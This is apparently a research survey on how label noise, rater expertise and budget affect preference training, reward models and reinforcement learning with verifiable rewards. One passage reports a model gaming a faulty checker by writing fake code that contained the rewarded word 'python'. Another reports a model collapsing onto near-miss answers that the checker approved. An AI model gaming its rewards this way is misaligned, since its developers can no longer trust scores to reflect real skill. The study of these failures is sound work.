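Experts agree more when they judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked AI models' answers to clinical questions, and pairs of them agreed on 84% of the answers (κ = 0.61). If they made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong about 9% of the time. Using 9% instead of the assumed 5% would lower the replacement ratio in the running example from 5.1 to 4.3, so the assumption is not far off for this kind of task. But the same physicians agreed much less on how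 difficult the questions were.

Agreement between experts spans a similar range on other medical tasks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time on one task and 88% on another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), agreement between two clinicians who judged the same 50 answers was only κ = 0.47.

AI judges sometimes match this level. On the two tasks with 77% and 88% agreement, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% and 91% of the time. But on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, the figure was about 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the eight models tested matched physicians on all five tasks, so a developer has to check an AI judge on each task separately. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI models came closer to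 the main expert panels than a second human panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases. In the study of missing information, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, much like the crowd workers who judged translations.

### Experts, crowds and AI models judging empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared all three kinds of rater on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Each question applied to only some of the conversations.

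| Raters compared | Median κ over the 21 questions |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| Experts and an AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.33 |

The AI model's apparent lead over the experts is partly an artefact, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. The crowd had the same advantage and still did much worse. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, notes the same problem with its own comparison with averaged expert scores.

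Crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In almost half the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings didn't close the gap, as one would expect if the workers share a bias. Even after an hour of training, crowd workers rating one set of conversations agreed less than the experts did.

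### Which tasks have a gap

Expertise matters more when the material being rated is better. Studies from 2009 and 2017 found that crowd workers could evaluate translation systems adequately with quality control. Läubli and colleagues argue that those findings may not apply to newer systems, which translate much better. The same is probably true of chatbots. As models improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters who were good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

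A developer can't judge from agreement among experts whether non-experts can do the job. Across Kumar and colleagues' questions, agreement among experts had a correlation of only 0.17 with agreement between experts and the crowd. Experts agreed with each other about unsolicited advice, with a κ of 0.69, but the crowd's agreement with them was 0.33. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the crowd's agreement with experts was 0.70, higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Most people recognise warmth from everyday life, as they do sadness in a headline, but the crowd did worse on questions that apply a professional standard. The gap can be wider still when a question needs specialist knowledge, as in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

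The choice between experts and the crowd also depends on whose opinion the developer wants. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median κ of 0.33 against 0.11. This may be only because the support seekers and the crowd both rated generously. But if the goal is for users to feel understood, the experts' ratings may be the wrong target, however consistent they are.

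## How much do wrong labels hurt preference training and reinforcement learning?

A gap between experts and non-experts matters only if it makes the trained model worse. Researchers usually measure this by deliberately corrupting some of the labels in a dataset and training on it. In these experiments, random mistakes do little visible damage until about a third of the labels are wrong, but mistakes that the model already tends to make can do noticeable damage when 10% are wrong.

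### Flipped preferences

Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that takes less compute and skips the reward model. For each comparison, DPO raises the chatbot's probability of writing the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the model before DPO training as the baseline.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) applied DPO to small models that summarise Reddit posts or reply to users. They treated a larger model's judgements as correct, which let them set the noise rate exactly. They measured the win rate as how often this judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was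 above 40%. The trained model won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%.

The square law, (1 − 2η)², would produce a curve of this shape if the dataset was very large. The summarisation data had 93,000 training entries, and Gao and colleagues sampled four pairs of answers per prompt, so there could have been up to 372,000 pairs. These would be equivalent to about 60,000 perfect labels at 30% noise, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. If 60,000 perfect labels are more than enough for the task, 30% noise will have little visible effect. The steep part of the curve would probably start at a lower noise rate for a developer with only 10,000 comparisons.

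Noise rates in real preference data are close to the bend in the curve. Gao and colleagues cite rates of 20% to 40% in datasets that developers have used, including 19% to 37% for crowd workers.

They also compared purely random label flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close calls. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. But under all three, the correct label remained the more likely one for every pair, so the experiment didn't test the effect of misconceptions that most raters share.

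Discarding the pairs that the judge scored nearly equally helped when the labeling errors were concentrated in those pairs, even though the best thresholds removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because the remaining pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled. The filter used the judge's own scores, which no developer would have, so a real filter would probably do worse.

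### Reward models that keep their accuracy but lose confidence

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models from four language models on four public preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88%.

These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves an accuracy of 66.5%, but keeping 79% leaves about 55%, which is three quarters of the way back to guessing.

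The reward models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5, as expected when training on flipped labels. If a reward model trained on clean labels would give an answer probability p of winning, the best fit to labels flipped at rate η is η + (1 − 2η)p, which always lies between 0.3 and 0.7 at 30% noise. At that noise level, a score lead of 2 points shrinks to 0.63 and a lead of 4 points to 0.81. A mildly unhelpful answer and a dangerous one can therefore end up with nearly the same score.

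Accuracy doesn't reflect this, since it depends only on which answer scores higher. But RLHF uses the scores themselves, usually weighing them against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Multiplying every score by a constant would make the reward stronger but wouldn't restore the distance between bad and very bad answers. The lost confidence can also help, though. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset halved the gap between predicted probabilities and actual results, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

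### What robust DPO subtracts

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for it during training. In ordinary DPO, the penalty for a comparison is L = −ln(probability the model gives to the labelled preference). Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

corrected penalty = [(1 − η) × L(as labelled) − η × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2η).

The subtracted term is the penalty the model would have received if the label had been reversed. At a noise rate of 30%, the corrected penalty is 1.75 times the ordinary one minus 0.75 times the reversed one.

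Suppose the model gives an 88% probability to B, the answer that warns about warfarin. The ordinary penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks B and 2.13 if the rater picks A. The corrected penalties are −1.37 and 3.63. Since 70% of raters pick B, the average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary penalty with a correct label. The two match at any probability the model gives B, so the corrected penalty is unbiased, meaning that on average it steers training as clean labels would.

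The correction doesn't recover the lost information. Individual penalties now swing between −1.37 and 3.63. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data.

In a test of robust DPO, a language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had been deliberately flipped. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. The task was very easy, however, and close calls had been discarded beforehand. Applying a version of the correction to the reward model before reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. An older method adds the penalty for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident. With DPO, it reached 0.83, worse than no correction.

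### When the error rate depends on the item

Robust DPO uses a single flip rate for all items. Suppose non-experts are wrong on 60% of warfarin questions but on 30% of items overall. If the developer sets η to 0.30, the average penalty on a warfarin question comes to

0.25 × L(right answer preferred) + 0.75 × L(wrong answer preferred).

With no correction, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the model would learn to give the wrong answer a 60% chance of being better. The correction raises that to 75% because it treats the minority on every question as mistaken, even when the minority is right, as it is here.

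On easy questions, where non-experts err only 5% of the time, the correction is too strong. The average penalty falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of the right answer. A separate η for each topic would solve both problems, but measuring it requires expert labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a penalty that needs only an upper limit on the noise rate. If p is the model's probability for the labelled preference, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

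−ln[(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected this expression because its average differs from the clean penalty. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that it still leads to the right preferences if every pair has a clear winner and the true noise rate is no higher than the chosen η. Their proof also covers error rates that vary by item, as long as η is at least the highest rate and below one half, a condition the warfarin question does not meet.

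They tested the methods on a dialogue dataset and on Reddit summaries, flipping some labels on purpose. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred a small Llama model's answers after preference training to the same model's answers before it.

| Task | Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
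| Dialogue | 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Summaries | 0% | 72.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Summaries | 20% | 64.6% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| Summaries | 40% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

The original labels already contained mistakes. If a quarter of them were wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all the labels would raise the noise rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. So the corrections work well against heavy random noise, and most of the benefit comes from using a correction at all.

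The new penalty is robust partly because it gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. With η set to 0.30, a label that goes against a 4-point lead changes the model about 2% as much as it would in ordinary DPO. This helps when the label is a slip, but when it is an expert's correction of a confident mistake by the model, the developer has paid $25 for a label with almost no effect.

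A model also tolerates more noise when it already distinguishes the items clearly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that ordinary preference training can stay accurate at noise rates approaching 50%, given enough data and two kinds of item that lie far apart in the model's internal representation. When they lie close together, training needs many more labels, and the number grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. In the paper's tests on a Llama model, statements for and against removing safety precautions lay less than a third as far apart as statements about acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Accuracy fell at lower noise rates on the safety statements than on the trade statements. If items that need an expert to tell them apart also lie close together in the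 model's representation, cheap labels will do worst where experts are most useful.

### The claim that models can learn from wrong answers

In RLVR, the model usually writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that the checking program scores above the group's average.

Several studies in 2025 suggested that the reference answers hardly needed to be right. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, entirely on supposedly wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, came within 5% of the accuracy from training on clean data. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, a related model still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

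*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows theoretically that random checking errors slow learning without changing where it ends, provided the checking program is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the rates of false approvals and false rejections both rose from 5% to 30%. These are the highest scores reached at any point in single training runs, so the comparison understates the harm from errors.

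Random checking errors average out when the model writes more answers to the same question, which takes more computing time but no new labels. Extra answers don't help if the reference answer is wrong, because it produces the same mistake every time.

### How wrong were the wrong answers?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the answer was in a form that the checking program didn't recognise.

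Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed. They inspected samples of 100 verdicts and revised GPT-5's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the dataset because the answers were judged correct or possibly correct, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

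The model scored lower after training on these problems than after training on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 8.5 on the AMC competitions and 10.0 on the harder AIME. It did no better than a model rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box, so it had apparently learned the expected format and little mathematics. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Replacing the reference answers with random numbers was worse still and left the model less accurate than before training.

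On average, the loss rose from 1.5 points when 10% of answers were wrong to 9.8 when all were. So "destructive" in the title is a strong word for the effect at realistic noise rates, though Zhu and Kang found some harm at every rate they tested.

Zhu and Kang also tested five improved training algorithms on data with half the answers wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data, and none was clearly better than ordinary training on the same noisy data. One of them corrects for a known noise rate, much like robust DPO. It didn't clearly help even when given the true rate, probably because these errors depend on the question. The wrong answers came from the model itself, so training rewarded the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data.

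### Mistakes by human annotators

Zhu and Kang's other experiment used human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 pairs and a second checked each correction. They found mistakes in 372, or 62%.

They trained five models on the original sample and on the corrected one, and tested them on questions with corrected answers. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels. The correction for known noise rates didn't reliably help here either.

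This is stronger evidence about human error than any of the experiments with artificial noise. But it covers only one task, at a very high error rate. Labels that are mostly wrong can still be useful here because the errors are spread over many queries.

### Why some models seemed not to need correct labels

MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Some of Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may therefore come from problems it had seen before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random and incorrect rewards clearly raised Qwen's MATH-500 score, but they barely helped the Llama model or lowered its score.

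Memorised problems may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that even coin-toss rewards can improve a model that can already do the task, because some of the random updates strengthen useful behaviour. The cause is still disputed, but either way, a higher score after training on wrong labels doesn't show that the labels taught the model anything. This problem affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model.

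A later study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), found less harm from noisy labels. It replaced correct references with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once 50% or more were wrong. These results conflict with Zhu and Kang's less than they seem to, because a model can improve on its starting point and still perform well below one trained on clean data.

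### Wrong answers the model would give anyway

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong reference answer can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise every attempt scores zero, none is above the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model does give the wrong reference answer, training reinforces it.

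They trained a small Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error. Before training, it averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Wrong references | Answers the model almost never gives | Answers the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The gap is small in the middle rows, but it was 5 to 8 points on three tests outside mathematics at the same noise rates.

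Mathematics is a favourable case because a problem has endless possible wrong answers, and the model never gives most of them. When the reference answer is "yes" or "no", as for the warfarin question, every wrong label names an answer that the model could easily give. The same is true of a preference comparison.

Yang and colleagues also repaired some labels without buying new ones. Early in training, correct answers became more common even on questions with wrong references, because the model was learning from the other questions. Their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer once that answer has stayed the most common and its share is growing. With half the references wrong, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 for the harmful kind of error and from 36.1 to 44.9 for the milder kind. The method only works when the model's most common answer becomes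 right. At 90% noise of the harmful kind, the model trained this way did about as well as the untrained one.

### Why random flips understate the harm of human error

When a label is flipped at random, correct labels on similar items outweigh it. But people's mistakes often follow a rule, such as "food makes ibuprofen safe", and a model can learn that rule as easily as a true one. People also tend to make plausible mistakes, which a language model trained on human writing is likely to make too. Zhu and Kang's test with random numbers shows that random errors can also be severe, but that test had no correct labels to outweigh them.

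It also matters whether the errors reject correct answers or approve wrong ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems using a checking program designed to make certain mistakes. When the program rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and eventually learned almost as well. When it approved answers that were close but wrong, the model soon produced almost nothing but approved answers and stopped improving well below the accuracy it could have reached. When it approved any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake code, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen.

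Random flips produce as many false rejections as false approvals when right and wrong answers are equally common. The crowd workers who judged translations and empathy mostly erred towards approval, which is more dangerous than erring towards rejection if a model can learn what wins approval. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Under the square law, labels that are 81% accurate would still be worth 38% as much as perfect ones.

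### Experiments with a fixed budget

Few of these experiments show what a developer should buy, because nearly all of them change the noise rate without changing the number of labels. In the running example, having two experts check each of the 600 BIRD queries would cost $30,000, which would buy 30,000 non-expert labels if the questions were free. Zhu and Kang didn't test whether training on a much larger uncorrected set would work as well as training on the corrected one.

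Yang and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they also trained on 4,000 problems with half the references wrong.

| Type of wrong answer, and test | 800 problems, 10% wrong | 4,000 problems, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model almost never gives it, mathematics | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| Model does give it, mathematics | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| Model almost never gives it, other subjects | 60.9 | 59.7 |
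| Model does give it, other subjects | 56.8 | 55.3 |

The smaller set did better in every row, even though it had only 720 correct references against 2,000. Some of the differences are tiny, and the first row is hard to explain if wrong answers of that type merely waste training steps. But if we take the results at face value, one reference with a 10% error rate was worth at least five with a 50% error rate, so the more accurate references would be the better buy at up to five times the price. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still be worth buying at 25 times the price.

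## What mix of cheap and expert labels draws the most from a pretrained model?

In experiments on pretrained language models, a mix of cheap and expert labels sometimes worked better than either kind alone. In the most direct test, cheap labels alone were best for the smallest budgets and accurate labels alone for the largest. For budgets in between, it was best to spend about half the money on each kind. The square law does not predict any benefit from mixing, because it treats one expert label as always worth the same number of cheap ones.

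### Learning a task or selecting an ability

The square law describes a learner that learns everything from its labels. A language model has trained on a large part of the internet, including drug leaflets and pharmacists' advice, before it sees any labels, so it may already be able to tell safe answers about warfarin from dangerous ones. In that case, the labels are only needed for what researchers call elicitation, which means getting the model to use that ability instead of sorting answers by length or politeness.

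Elicitation can take few labels. Suppose the model could sort answers in eight ways, one by safety and seven unrelated to safety and so wrong on half the items. To keep the risk of picking a wrong one to 5%, the earlier bound requires 289 non-expert labels or 57 expert labels. The earlier example, with a thousand candidates and a stricter target, needed about 46 times as many of either kind. At the illustrative prices, the non-expert labels cost $289 and the expert labels $1,425, so cheap labels are still the better way to make the choice. Once the choice is made, however, more cheap labels add nothing, and they may do harm if their errors follow a pattern.

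### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The idea became prominent through a 2023 project at OpenAI on a different question, which was how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the person. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new items, then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was

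gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right on 70% of items, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the student recovered only about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels.

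Reward models trained on preference comparisons of ChatGPT's answers did much worse, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Preference comparisons are a large part of what developers buy, so the results on language tasks probably overstate how much of the gap they would recover with this kind of label.

The students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment takes correct labels, so a few expert labels can be useful even if the developer never trains on them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training too long on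 weak labels. Its bounds on the student's error depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but this result may not carry over to human raters. A small model's mistakes can be hard for another model to imitate, and Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to reproduce.

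### Cheap labels first, accurate labels second

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked whether some of the money should go to better labels, a question Burns and colleagues did not address. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks, and their main results are averages over three of them: HellaSwag (whether a continuation of a passage is plausible), SocialIQA (everyday social situations) and CosmosQA (what a short story implies).

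The student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The cheap labels came from a Qwen model one sixteenth that size, and the accurate ones from the benchmarks' answer keys. Mallen and Belrose priced an accurate label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10. The dollars are fictitious, so a budget of $257 means enough to buy 257 accurate labels.

Their basic method, sequential fine-tuning, trains the student first on cheap labels and then on accurate labels for other items. Each stage ends when the student stops improving on labels held back for checking, and the budget covers those labels too. The table shows the best result at each budget. The last two columns convert the published shares into purchases, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

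| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap | Labels bought | Money spent on accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 cheap | 0% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 cheap | 0% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,220 cheap, 135 accurate | 53% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 cheap, 980 accurate | 96% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 accurate | 100% |

At a budget of $257, about half the money goes to accurate labels, even though 90% of the labels are cheap. The 90% is rounded, so the true share spent on accurate labels could be anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds.

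Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, which covers the smallest budgets, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind for the student to finish learning from them, and every dollar should go to cheap labels. In the mixed regime, the developer can afford enough cheap labels but not enough accurate ones, so the best plan is to buy cheap labels until they stop helping and spend the rest on accurate ones. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough accurate labels and doesn't need cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose start this regime at about $1,024, although the best mixture at $1,025 still includes $42 worth of cheap labels.

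The replacement ratio R therefore changes with the budget. It stays below the price ratio of 10 while the student is still learning the task from cheap labels, and rises above 10 once more cheap labels add little. Shared errors produced a similar crossover in the earlier calculation for averages, but there the developer's best choice was to switch entirely from one kind of label to the other.

At $257, mixing ten-cent labels with accurate ones scored at least 14 points higher than buying only accurate labels would have. This minimum comes from Mallen and Belrose's repeat of the experiment with cheap labels at $0.50, where the best result for $257 was 63%. Buying only accurate labels was one of the options, so it can't have scored higher than that. The accurate labels in the ten-cent mixture added at most 7 points, because ten-cent labels alone would have reached at least 70%, a score that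 takes only $65 of them. At $1,025, accurate labels alone scored 80% and the mixture scored 82%, a difference that could be chance.

In the running example, the $10,000 budget would buy 400 expert labels, which puts it in the mixed regime. An even split may therefore be better than spending everything on non-experts, which is what the square law recommends. The best split may be somewhat different, since the price ratio here is 25 instead of 10.

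### Prompts and uncertain items

A few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before each new item, can provide part of the benefit of cheap labels at almost no cost. When Mallen and Belrose added two examples with cheap labels to every prompt during training, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% at $65 and from 82% to 84% at $1,025. At $257, the best mixture stayed at 77%, but accurate labels alone now reached 73%, with a variation of 10 points between runs. This reduced the advantage of mixing from 14 points to about 4, so much of the original gap reflects a training method that used accurate labels poorly.

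The accuracy of the training labels mattered a lot, but it hardly mattered whether the examples in the prompt had correct answers, as one would expect if those examples mostly identify the task. Prompting couldn't replace training, though, because few-shot prompts without any fine-tuning never got beyond 58%.

Mallen and Belrose also tried to choose better items for the accurate labels. After the cheap stage, they used uncertainty sampling, which picks the items on which the student's prediction is closest to 50–50. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at the larger budgets. With this method, the experts can't start until the first stage of training is over. It also misses confident mistakes. A student that has learned from non-experts that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin won't be uncertain about it, so an expert would never see the question.

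The confidence term that had worked so well for Burns and colleagues didn't help here. With it, accuracy at $257 was 76%.

### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, to test how the size of the student model affects the results. An older OpenAI model supplied cheap labels that were 70.2% accurate, almost exactly the rate assumed for non-experts in the running example. The smaller Llama model did not reliably learn the task from 256 or even 1,024 accurate labels, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters largely learned it from the same numbers.

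OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with just 10 accurate labels, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels were worth buying for it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already trained this model to answer questions, possibly including many like these. Still, ten expert labels would cost $250 in the running example. When a strong model already handles the material well, the choice between cheap and expert labels barely matters, and a developer will spend most of the budget elsewhere.

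### How far the three regimes reach

Mallen and Belrose's budgets apparently leave out the cost of training their cheap labeller. They trained it on 8,000 correct labels per task, which at $1 each would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. A developer who hires people as cheap labellers, or prompts an existing AI model, doesn't have that expense.

No human raters took part, and the small model's mistakes may be easier or harder for the student to copy than a person's. The accurate labels were also correct by definition, whereas experts make mistakes. Mallen and Belrose varied the price of cheap labels from $0.01 to $0.50. The order of the regimes seems fairly robust to this price, but the budgets at which one regime gives way to the next depend on it. At one cent per label, $17 of cheap labels was enough to reach the 70% that cost $65 at ten cents per label.

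The tasks also suited elicitation. They were all yes-or-no judgments on subjects common in pretraining data, and no student needed to be right more than 99% of the time. Mallen and Belrose point out that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples made the student better at new questions with unrelated content, so it must have had most of the ability beforehand. The model has no such ability for questions about a drug that came onto the market after pretraining, so the labels have to supply the facts.

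### Which errors a student inherits

When Mallen and Belrose used a larger Qwen model as the labeller, the mixed regime became less pronounced because cheap labels alone did better. However, Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several cheap sources can be the wrong one to choose.

Suppose two groups of raters score chatbot answers, and a reward model learns to predict the scores from the text. One group scores more harshly towards the end of a shift, and the other gives extra points for a confident tone. With enough labels, the first group's errors average out because the text doesn't show when an answer was scored. But the model learns to give confident answers higher scores, because tone is part of the text.

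Li and Cai make this exact for a simple kind of student that finds the best fit, by squared error, among the patterns it can represent. Call the true scores f and the source's errors e, so that the labels are f + e. The errors have a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. With unlimited labels,

student's error = A + representable part of the source's error

source's error = representable part + unrepresentable part.

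A is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels. The first line holds because the student learns the representable part of f + e. Its predictions therefore include the representable part of e and lack the part of f that the student can't represent. These two differences from f are uncorrelated, so their squares add. The student has a lower error than its source exactly when the unrepresentable part of the source's error is larger than A.

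In Li and Cai's example, A is 2 and two sources each have a total error of 5, split into components of 4 and 1. The student's error is A plus the component it can represent. If it can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the source's own. By the same formula, a third source with a total error of 8, of which the student can represent only 0.5, would leave the student with an error of 2.5, so the least accurate source would produce the most accurate student.

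A student that could represent everything would inherit every systematic error in its labels. Burns and colleagues make the same point about unlimited data, which would in principle make their students perfect imitators. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, which suggests that the order in which a model learns patterns and how early training stops also matter.

A developer can't learn from cheap labels alone, however many there are, which part of their errors a student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two situations that have the same labels from two sources but different true scores. A student trained on the first source does worse than that source in one situation and better in the other, and a developer without correct labels can't tell which situation applies. Choosing between sources takes few correct labels, because the number needed depends on how many sources there are, while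 the number needed to train a student grows with the complexity of the task.

### Clean labels with or without cheap ones

Li and Cai also work out when cheap labels are worth having at all if the developer owns n clean ones. The developer trains a student on each of s cheap sources, then uses the clean labels to decide how much weight each student gets. The expected error above the floor is

M + (σ² + M) × (s − 1) / (n − s),

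where M is the error that the best possible weighting would leave and σ² is the variance of the random noise in the clean labels. A student trained on clean labels alone has an expected error of at least σ²d/n, where d is, roughly, the number of separate features that it has to learn.

For example, with three sources, σ² = 1, M = 0.25 and d = 200, the errors are as follows.

| Clean labels | Cheap and clean labels | Clean labels alone, at best |
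|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Cheap labels are useful here when the developer has fewer than about 800 clean ones. This threshold is about n = σ²(d − s + 1)/M, so it is higher when the task is complex and the sources are good. The table treats d as fixed, although it grows somewhat with the number of labels. If pretraining leaves the student only 10 features to learn instead of 200, the threshold falls from about 800 clean labels to about 30. This fits the MMLU results, where cheap labels did not help the strongest student.

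The formulas are less general than the argument behind them. They assume normally distributed data and a student whose predictions respond linearly to its labels, such as a fixed network with one trainable layer on top. Developers usually train much more of the network. The formulas also use the clean labels only to set the weights. Mallen and Belrose's second stage, which continues training on the clean labels, could keep cheap labels useful beyond the crossing. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to teaching value in practice.

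### Filtering the cheap labels

A developer can also discard cheap labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small extra network that estimates the probability that an answer is right from the cheap labeller's internal state at the end of the answer. The network is trained on items with known answers and then scores the labels on new items. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

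The table shows accuracy in percent for six labeller-student pairs. In each row, the last three columns use the same number of labels.

| Task | Cheap labeller | Student before training | Unfiltered cheap labels | Filtered cheap labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
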